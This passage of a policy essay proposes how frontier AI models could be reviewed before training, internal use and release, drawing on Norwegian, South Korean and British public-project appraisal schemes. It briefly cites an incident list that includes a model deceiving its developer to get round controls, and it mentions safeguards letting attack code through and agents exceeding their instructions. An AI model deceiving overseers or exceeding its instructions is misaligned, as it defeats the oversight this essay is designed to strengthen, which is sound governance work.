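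Five full reviews of every model would overwhelm the few qualified testers. Two gates could cover most of the risk if the first had two steps, as Norway allows for QA1. At the first gate, reviewers would examine the plan before training, then the model before staff used it for ordinary work. The second gate would come before any outside customer got access. Since staff have to run a model to test it, the rules would have to define when "ordinary work" begins, perhaps when the model is first used on the company's real code or systems.

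### Which models to review

A threshold for review gives people a reason to stay just below it. South Korea requires a preliminary feasibility study for large public projects, and for most of the scheme's history the threshold was 50 billion won. Asia Economy's *Feasibility Assessment for Projects Under 50 Billion Won* reports that ministries and local governments often understated costs to avoid the study. For example, the promoters of an airport at Seosan were reportedly resubmitting the project at a lower cost after it had failed its study. The finance ministry responded by piloting lighter reviews of projects between 10 billion and 50 billion won.

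AI developers could avoid thresholds too.

| Threshold | When it is known | How a developer could avoid it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Before training | Split the training into several runs, or train a small model on a large one's answers | Count linked runs together |
| Measured ability | After training | Test half-heartedly | Have reviewers run the tests |
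| Revenue | Every year | Put the model in a small subsidiary | Count the whole group's revenue |
| Type of use | Before each use | Describe a hospital's triage system as office software | Judge the system by what it does |

Computing is the only one of these that says much about a model's likely ability before it exists, so it suits the first gate. But it goes out of date. Suppose better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with a third of the computing each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need far fewer in two years:

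10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A model could fall well below California's threshold and be just as dangerous as one above it. Measured ability is therefore a better trigger for the later reviews. Revenue is a weak indicator of danger and is more useful for deciding who can afford the fees.

Norway's rule that linked projects count together would address the simplest way to evade review, which is to split training into smaller runs. If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then continued training it with another 6 × 10^25, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, and the model would need a review.

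Norway's threshold for digital projects is 30 per cent of its general one, which is a precedent for treating some kinds of AI model more strictly. An AI scheme could review general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but review models trained mainly on biology or hacking above 3 × 10^25. The exact ratio would be a guess, but a small specialised model can be more dangerous than a large one used mostly for everyday tasks.

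### Changes that should reopen an approval

Developers update models often, and most updates don't need a new review. Norway's change log offers a way to sort them. For each significant change, the developer would record the reason, who decided it and how it affected the test results. But a developer that judged the significance of its own changes, as Norwegian ministries do, would have a strong reason to call them all minor.

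South Korea has a firmer rule, which requires a project's feasibility to be reassessed if its total cost rises by more than 20 per cent, according to the Korea Development Institute's *Public and Private Infrastructure Investment Management Center*. The institute, a public research body that carries out most of the studies, completed 977 preliminary studies and 340 of these reassessments between 1999 and 2023, so the rule is used in practice.

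A fixed percentage works less well for AI test scores, which vary by chance. Suppose a model solved 40 of 200 hacking tasks when reviewers approved it. A 20 per cent rise would take it to 48, but the same model, unchanged, would solve at least 48 of 200 new tasks of the same difficulty about one time in six. A 50 per cent rise, to 60 tasks, would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

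Small changes also add up. Ten updates that each raise a score by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that reviewers examined, rather than with the previous update.

Some changes should reopen an approval whatever the scores:

- The developer weakens a safeguard that the reviewers relied on.
- The model gets new powers, such as spending money or working unattended for days.
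- The developer offers it to a much wider group or lets people download it.
- A serious incident occurs. The FRONTIER Act's list includes theft of the model, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026).

A model should go through the first gate again if it is given a new purpose. Norway has a similar rule for its state road and railway companies, which otherwise check their own costs. According to Finansdepartementet, a project may have to go through QA1 again if one of these companies recommends a solution that substantially changes the original choice.

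### Levers over private developers

Norway and Britain enforce their reviews through control of public funding. Most AI developers don't depend on public money, so an approval requirement for their deployments would have to be enforced another way.

The most direct control is over **market access**, where a developer may not sell a model until it has passed review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment.

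Controls on sales don't cover a model that a company keeps for itself, so the SAFE AI Act is more like a factory safety permit than a licence to sell a product. Its main drawback is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

Other proposals would intervene later or more bluntly. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block models and would place a duty of care on developers, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

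**Procurement** is easier to use, because a government can refuse to buy unreviewed models. It is also weaker, because a developer that earned $50 billion a year, $1 billion of it from government, could skip the review and lose only 2 per cent of its revenue.

**Liability** makes developers pay for harm. It doesn't require a gate, but it could support one if courts treated ignoring a reviewer's warning as evidence of negligence. It works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. AI Futures Notes also raises the concern that liability would delay public release without affecting internal use. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that internal models can cause harm that someone could sue over. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

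### What South Korea's near-veto achieved

Reviewers' findings can be advisory, as in Norway. They can also require the developer to publicly accept each recommendation or explain why not, or a bad result can block the project. South Korea comes closest to a veto, since ministries may normally request money only for projects that the study recommends.

South Korea adopted preliminary feasibility studies in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Park (2024) reports in *Linking Public Investment Management to Public Financial Management* that earlier feasibility studies led to only one rejection between 1994 and 1998, when the ministries that wanted the projects had more control. Under the new system, Jongyearn Lee (2020) found in *Trick or Treat?*, 266 of 712 scored cases between 1999 and 2018, or 37 per cent, fell below the pass mark. Norway's Cabinet rejected about one in twenty projects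 that had been through QA1.

The results also had a real influence on budget decisions. *The Impact of the Korean Preliminary Feasibility Study on Budgetary Decisions* (Sungwon Lee, 2014) followed 204 projects from 2006 to 2010.

| Result of the study | Funded | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 107 (82%) | 24 |
| Not recommended | 9 (12%) | 64 |

Some of the 64 might have been refused anyway, because budget officials are also reluctant to fund weak projects. Still, a gap this wide is much stronger evidence of influence than anything from Britain's gate reviews. The gap doesn't prove that the right projects failed review. KDI estimates that its reviews have saved 224 trillion won, but that figure leaves out any benefits the rejected projects would have brought.

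Whether a project passes depends partly on the analysts' judgment. They score it on economics, policy and regional balance, choose weights for the three within set limits, and combine them into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 needed to pass. The planned Beulnae railway, near Seoul, was expected to bring only 0.91 won of benefits for each won spent, yet it passed with 0.508. With average weights it would have scored 0.461 and failed. In Jongyearn Lee's data, a third of the cases whose costs exceeded their benefits passed. There can be good reasons for this, such as helping a poor region, but analysts who can make a project pass through their choice of weights will come under pressure to do so.

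Politicians have also found ways round the studies, and a World Bank expert quoted in a Korean newspaper column called the system "a victim of its own success". *Exemption from Preliminary Feasibility Study at 2.2 Trillion Won* (Jang, 2021) reports that the government exempted more than half of projects in each year from 2018 to 2020. After the government eased the criteria, the pass rate for infrastructure outside the capital region rose from 52 to 89 per cent.

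In March 2026 the government announced that it would double the threshold for roads, railways and similar projects to 100 billion won (Asia Economy, *Pre-Feasibility for Population-Declining Regions to Focus Less on 'Economic Feasibility'*). The Seosan airport project was below the new threshold. In August the cabinet exempted a cluster of AI data centres, a programme for Korean AI chips and many other projects to speed them up (Financial News, *Semiconductor, AI, and Regional Medical School Projects Exempted from Preliminary Feasibility Reviews*, 2026).

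An AI regulator with a broad veto would face the same pressure, probably from a government that wanted its own country's developers to win. A narrow veto would be easier to defend. The regulator could block a model only for a short list of extreme dangers, such as substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or a serious risk of losing control of the model, and would have to give reasons that a court could examine. Reviewers would still advise on everything, and the developer would have to answer them publicly.

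The government could still exempt a model, but only by a published decision that covered that model alone and expired after six months. The exemption would remove the veto but not the review. South Korea usually does something similar, since KDI checks the size and cost of many exempted projects.

### One release from plan to update

Suppose a company wants to train a model for programming and cyber defence, using 2 × 10^26 operations. It would pass through the two gates like this:

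| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | **Gate 1, first step.** The company submits its plan, and a public body draws a review group by lot. |
| 8 February | The reviewers advise the company to run its tests on machines with no connection to the internet. |
| 15 February | The company agrees and starts training. |
| 17 May | **Gate 1, second step.** Training ends and sealed tests begin. |
| 7 June | The model solves 60 of 200 hacking tasks, against a forecast of 40. The reviewers advise limiting it to 200 employees and recording everything it does. |
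| 14 June | Those employees start using it. |
| 5 July | **Gate 2.** The company submits its case for release. |
| 2 August | The reviewers report that some requests for attack code still get past the safeguards. They advise releasing the model only to selected customers. |
| 9 August | The regulator's deadline for a veto passes. The company publishes its answer and gives the model to 50 organisations that defend computer systems. |
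| 20 September | The reviewers confirm that a new filter works, and the company releases the model to the public. |
| 15 November | The company wants to let the model work unattended for three days. Gate 2 reopens for this feature only. |

On 2 August the company could have rejected the advice and prepared a general release. It would have had to explain its decision publicly, and the regulator would have had a week to decide whether the danger was on its list. The 7 June review matters most for risks inside the company, because the model turned out to be much better at hacking than anyone had forecast and staff had not yet connected it to real systems.

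### Delay, leaks, competition and false reassurance

The reviews delayed the example company's first release by 13 weeks. Without them, the company would have started training on 11 January, given the model to staff after a week of its own tests, and released it on 10 May. The first step could take place while the company was still gathering data and computer chips, which would save five weeks. Starting the reviewers' release tests while staff were using the model would save another three, leaving a delay of five weeks. Fixed deadlines would also help, provided the clock stopped when a company's documents were too thin to assess, as it does in Norway.

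AI Futures Notes makes a more fundamental argument, that delaying public release can be dangerous. If a company uses a powerful model internally for months while the public has only weaker ones, outside researchers can't study it, society has less time to adapt, and a few people gain a large advantage. The company may also use the model to build its successor, which could inherit any hidden flaws. This is a strong argument against requiring approval only before public release, but a much weaker one against a scheme that also delays internal use. The post recommends delaying release only if developers also slow internal use and development.

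Unreleased models are valuable, and every reviewer is another person who might leak secrets or fall for a hacker's trick. Reviewers can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and never taking a copy of the model. METR accepts that openness sometimes comes at the expense of security. But a review before training would also check how well the company guards its models, which at a careless company could prevent more thefts than the reviewers' presence would allow.

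**Foreign competition.** A five-week delay could matter to a developer whose foreign rival is five weeks behind, but much less to one that is a year ahead. A rule based on market access would also apply to foreign companies that sell in the same country. Delaying a model's release also slows rivals a little, because they can use a released model in their own research or train their models on its answers. Delaying internal use slows only the company under review.

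The full solution would be an agreement between countries. According to the office of US Representative Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Their statement shows that many people in the industry would accept limits if their competitors did, but it is not binding. Until an agreement exists, a government that believes it is falling behind in AI will be tempted to exempt its own developers, as South Korea exempted its AI data centres.

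A company could advertise that its model had passed an independent review, and customers might then drop precautions of their own, even though the reviewers' tests will miss some dangers. Reviewers can't fully prevent this, but they can make it less likely by refusing to give a single score or a pass. Each report should state the version they examined, the dangers they tested for and those they didn't, and the date after which nobody should rely on the report. The Beulnae railway passed its study although its costs were expected to exceed its benefits, and someone told only that it had passed would not have known this.

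## Publishing reviews and keeping a record of outcomes

To judge whether a reviewer was right, someone has to keep the review and later compare it with what happened. Norway does this more thoroughly than Britain, so it has better evidence.

### Norway's archive

Under the 2025 circular from Finansdepartementet, each project must send six documents to NTNU's Concept programme:

- the concept appraisal
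- the QA1 report
- the report on the preliminary project, including the agency's own uncertainty analysis
- the QA2 report
- the final version of the management plan
- a final report on whether the project met its delivery targets

Researchers can therefore compare two forecasts of the same project, the agency's and the reviewers', with the result. Odeck and colleagues needed such records to make this comparison for roads, and found that the reviewers' estimates came closer to the final cost.

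The archive has gaps. Projects are not allowed to send classified information, which matters most for defence. Reporting to the programme is optional for the regional health authorities and for the state companies that run the electricity grid, the airports, the railways and some main roads.

The circular also sets no deadline for publishing a review. The programme's website has a section for review reports, but before 2014 Bakke and colleagues needed more than a year to collect them.

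The programme keeps its project data in a database called Trailbase. Finansdepartementet's *Gjennomføringsbrev for Concept-programmet 2026* (2026) grants the programme NOK 13.6 million for 2026 and in return requires it to keep Trailbase up to date, start at least two evaluations of finished projects and complete at least three. Norway has put 237 projects through QA2 in about 25 years, or nine or ten a year, so three evaluations a year would cover roughly a third of them. That is enough to learn from if the programme doesn't favour successful projects, and it could ensure this by choosing some of the projects by lot.

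It is less clear how much agencies learn from this. The ministry's letter sets targets for the number of Trailbase users and newsletter readers, but none for whether findings change later projects. NTNU's Concept programme lists a 2024 article by Volden and Klakegg, two of the scheme's leading researchers, subtitled "Missing Out on Learning Opportunities". People so close to the scheme had little reason to choose that subtitle if learning were going well, though a subtitle is not evidence.

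### Britain's yearly figures

In 2012 the British government had still not decided whether to publish anything about individual major projects. The National Audit Office argued that it should, because publication would make departments more accountable and encourage them to cooperate with reviewers.

The government agreed the next year. Its *Transparency policy on the Government’s Major Projects Portfolio (GMPP)* (2013) requires departments to publish each project's aims, rating, whole-life budget, spending forecast, and start and end dates. A department must explain any significant delay, and any gap of more than 5 per cent between the budget and the forecast for the year. If the rating is poor, the department must also say what it is doing about the problems.

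The public therefore sees the colour and the department's response, but not the reviewers' reasons or recommendations. The policy also does not require departments to publish the original budget alongside the current one, so anyone calculating an overrun has to look through earlier years. This became harder in 2026, when NISTA converted all the figures to 2024–25 prices for the first time and warned readers not to compare them directly with previous reports. Benefits are even harder to track. The 2026 data include a value for the benefits of only one of the 38 military projects.

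The 2013 policy allowed the government six months between collecting the data and publishing them. The government has since become faster. It published the data for 31 March 2025 on 11 August (NISTA, 2025), 133 days later, and took 104 days in 2026. However, the policy covers only projects in the central portfolio, so when the government cut the portfolio from 189 projects to 81 in April 2026, the publication rules stopped applying to more than 100 projects.

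Under the policy, departments can withhold information, but they should do so sparingly, judge each item separately and reconsider most exemptions from time to time. They can withhold information on national security grounds only if doing so is necessary to protect national security, not just because the information relates to it.

These are good tests, but each department applies them to its own projects. For example, Salisbury CND, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports in *Secrecy over new warhead factory at Aldermaston* (2025) that a new facility at the Atomic Weapons Establishment had a public rating in January 2025, but that the government withheld the new rating in August on security grounds. Outsiders can't tell whether the security risk had changed or the project was doing worse.

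### The identity-card reviews

Britain's longest argument about publishing reviews was over a plan for national identity cards. Reviewers examined the plan in June 2003 and January 2004. In January 2005, while Parliament was debating the identity cards bill, Mark Dziecielewski, a member of the public, asked for both reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Mark Oaten, an MP, asked for the colour rating. The Office of Government Commerce refused to release the full reports, and the Treasury refused to release the rating.

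| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2006 | The identity-card bill becomes law |
| July and October 2006 | The Information Commissioner orders disclosure |
| May 2007 | The Information Tribunal, which hears appeals, upholds the orders |
| April 2008 | The High Court quashes the Tribunal's decision |
| February 2009 | A new Tribunal orders disclosure again |
| March 2009 | The government publishes both reports |

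The High Court sent the case back because the first Tribunal had relied on a parliamentary committee's conclusions, which courts may not do under the rules that protect Parliament's proceedings. This point had little to do with whether the reports should be public, but it helped to delay their release by almost two years. The law had been in force for three years before anyone outside government could read the reviewers' doubts.

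The government's main argument was that reviews work only if people can speak freely. Its lawyer listed 14 kinds of harm in the case recorded in the Information Tribunal's *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2007). Officials would become guarded or refuse interviews, reviewers would write bland reports or leave, and project owners would put off a review until they were confident of a green rating. Seven witnesses, mostly current or former officials, supported him. They believed that even a remote chance of publication would undermine a system that had, by the government's account, saved £1.5 billion in two years. (As the 2010 audit found, nobody had a standard way to measure such savings.)

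The commissioner's lawyer replied that junior officials worry more about their bosses, who already read the reports, than about newspapers. He also pointed out that reviewers don't attribute comments to individuals and could keep protecting their sources if the reports became public. The Tribunal accepted a real risk of some harm but did not find harm more likely than not, and it called the government's predictions "overstated".

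### Candour and accountability

By 2009 there was some evidence on who was right. The first Tribunal had ordered publication almost two years earlier, so everyone involved in gate reviews knew that their words might be made public. Yet the Information Tribunal's *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2009) reports that the government's own witnesses accepted that the reviews had continued much as before, with no noticeable decline in quality. Of about 1,500 reviewers, only two had said they wanted to stop.

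These admissions are fairly persuasive because they hurt the witnesses' own case. But the government had not yet published any reports, and reviewers may have expected it to win in the end. They were reacting to the threat of publication, which may affect reviewers less than seeing their reports on the front page.

Two pieces of evidence from the 2007 hearing favour secrecy. Witnesses said people were often more open in a department's internal reviews than in gate reviews by outsiders. Both were confidential, so people seem to become less candid as the audience grows. A retired Treasury official who had led many gate reviews also said he always wrote them diplomatically in case they leaked. His evidence shows that fear of publicity affects how reviewers write, but also that secrecy hadn't removed the fear.

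The evidence that publishing reviews makes governments act on them is no stronger. HS2 was rated Amber/Red in 2012, when the reports were secret, and again in 2015, when the rating was public. Ministers continued with the project both times. MPs started work on the HS2 bill without reports that might have influenced them, but nobody can show that the reports would have changed their votes.

A clearer benefit of publication is that outsiders can check the reviewers, as the Norwegian journalists did in their recount. Nobody could do the same for British gate reviews, because the reports are mostly private and contain few figures to compare with outcomes.

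Candour and publication also conflict less than the identity-card case suggests, because it is mostly people's names that need protecting. The High Court's *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2008) describes a further decision, from June 2007, in which the Tribunal would have named the politicians the reviewers interviewed and the official responsible for the programme. It would have hidden most other names and given only the number and status of the people interviewed.

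As another compromise, a parliamentary committee had suggested in 2004 that the government publish a summary within six weeks of each review if it could justify keeping the full report secret. This would have given MPs the main findings on identity cards before they saw the bill. The government didn't adopt the proposal. Even after publishing the identity-card reports, it said its general approach would stay the same, according to the newsletter PL&B.

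### What an AI record would contain

An outcome record for AI should store forecasts alongside results, as Norway does. The table shows what such a record might contain for the programming model in the previous section, which its developer first released to 50 organisations that defend computer systems.

| Entry | Example | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers examined | Version 1.0, for use by 50 selected organisations | At release |
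| Reviewers' forecast | A 3% chance of a serious incident within a year; 1–4% of requests for attack code will get past the safeguards in monthly tests | At release |
| Decision and reasons | The company puts off general release because the safeguards still let some attack code through | At release |
| Conditions | Customers keep records of use; a new filter before general release | At release |
| Incidents | In month seven, a customer's employee uses the model to break into a supplier's network | Once the company has fixed the weakness |
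| Whether the forecast held | One serious incident; the monthly tests stayed within the range 10 times out of 12 | After a year |

The reviewers would have to submit their forecast before the release, and nobody could change it afterwards. They would need to define "serious incident" in advance, or a developer could later argue that a break-in was minor. The state laws that require developers to report incidents would supply some of the information, but an independent body should judge whether each forecast was correct.

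Each forecast should apply to the release that actually takes place. Suppose the reviewers estimate that an unrestricted release has a 20 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, and the company then restricts it. If no serious incident follows, nobody learns whether the estimate was right. The reviewers should therefore make a second forecast for the restricted version.

The record should also cover models that a developer held back, where reviewers had the most influence, and models that a government exempted from review, where they had none. Updates on each model should continue after a newer one replaces it, to avoid Britain's mistake of losing track of projects before they finish.

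### What should stay secret

Publishing some findings would help attackers, such as ways to get round a model's safeguards or software flaws that nobody has fixed. Test questions also need to stay secret, because developers could train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. Companies have a fair claim to keep their training methods and security arrangements private, and customers' conversations with a model should stay out of the record altogether.

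The British exemption tests would work well here if someone other than the developer applied them. The developer could ask the body that keeps the record to withhold a passage, and in the public version the body would state what kind of information was missing and when the decision would next be reconsidered. It might publish a passage about a jailbreak three months after the company had blocked the jailbreak, but it would never publish instructions for making a weapon. A fixed delay for everything would be simpler but worse. The British government had a working rule based on two years for gate reviews, and the 2009 Tribunal called that period arbitrary.

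The full record should still be open to the regulator and to approved researchers working under security rules. As with the identity-card reports, the public version could name the executive who approved the release, but not the engineers who told the reviewers about its problems.

### Why counting incidents would take decades

If serious incidents are rare, judging AI reviews by whether reviewed models cause fewer of them would take a very large number of releases.

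Suppose a serious incident follows 5 per cent of releases without a review, and that review halves the rate to 2.5 per cent. Researchers want a test with the usual standards, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if review makes no difference and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. These standards correspond to the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of releases needed in each group:

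(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) / (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

They would need about 900 releases with a review and 900 without. If developers made 40 high-risk releases a year and half of them went through review, collecting that many would take 45 years. If only 1 per cent of unreviewed releases led to a serious incident, each group would need about 4,700 releases.

Roads are much easier to study because each one produces a final cost, which shows how far the estimate was out. Suppose that cost overruns typically vary by about 20 percentage points around their average (the standard deviation). With 20 roads before a reform and 20 after it, the same test could detect a difference of about 18 points:

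(1.96 + 0.84) × 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 18

The 40 Norwegian roads that Odeck and colleagues studied differed by 24 points, so the sample was large enough to show a change, but not to prove that the reviews caused it. An AI release that causes no incident provides far less information, because the good outcome may have been luck.

Even 1,800 releases might not settle the matter. AI models change so quickly that results from the first ten years might be a poor guide to the next ten. The outcomes of different releases are also linked, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and one clever attacker could cause a dozen incidents in a month.

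### Measures that give an answer sooner

Reviewers' forecasts can be checked for accuracy within months if they predict things that happen often. Reviewers could forecast what share of harmful requests will get past the safeguards, how often an AI agent will exceed its instructions in its first month of use, or how soon outsiders will find a serious jailbreak. For each, they would give a range they believe has an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

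Five forecasts for each of ten releases would make 50. If the reviewers judged uncertainty well, about 40 of the results should fall within their ranges. If only 30 did, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow. Good forecasters would do that badly only about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together. Researchers check Norway's P50 and P85 estimates in the same way.

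Reviewers could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the body should also reward narrow ones. Accurate forecasts of common problems also don't guarantee accurate forecasts of disasters. A reviewer who predicts refusal rates well may still misjudge how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon.

**Defects fixed before release** reflect a review's purpose more closely. The record would count the serious weaknesses that reviewers found, how many the developer fixed, and whether the fixes held up on retesting. A high count could mean a careful reviewer or a careless developer. Reviewers might also pad their reports with trivial faults, so someone else should judge how serious each one is.

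The more important question is how many defects the reviewers missed. Two teams working separately on the same model can give a rough answer. Suppose the first finds 20 serious weaknesses and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second team found half of what the first team found, so it probably found about half of everything:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different weaknesses between them, so by this estimate about five remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious weaknesses. If the two lists hardly overlapped, the developer would have good reason to delay the release and keep looking.
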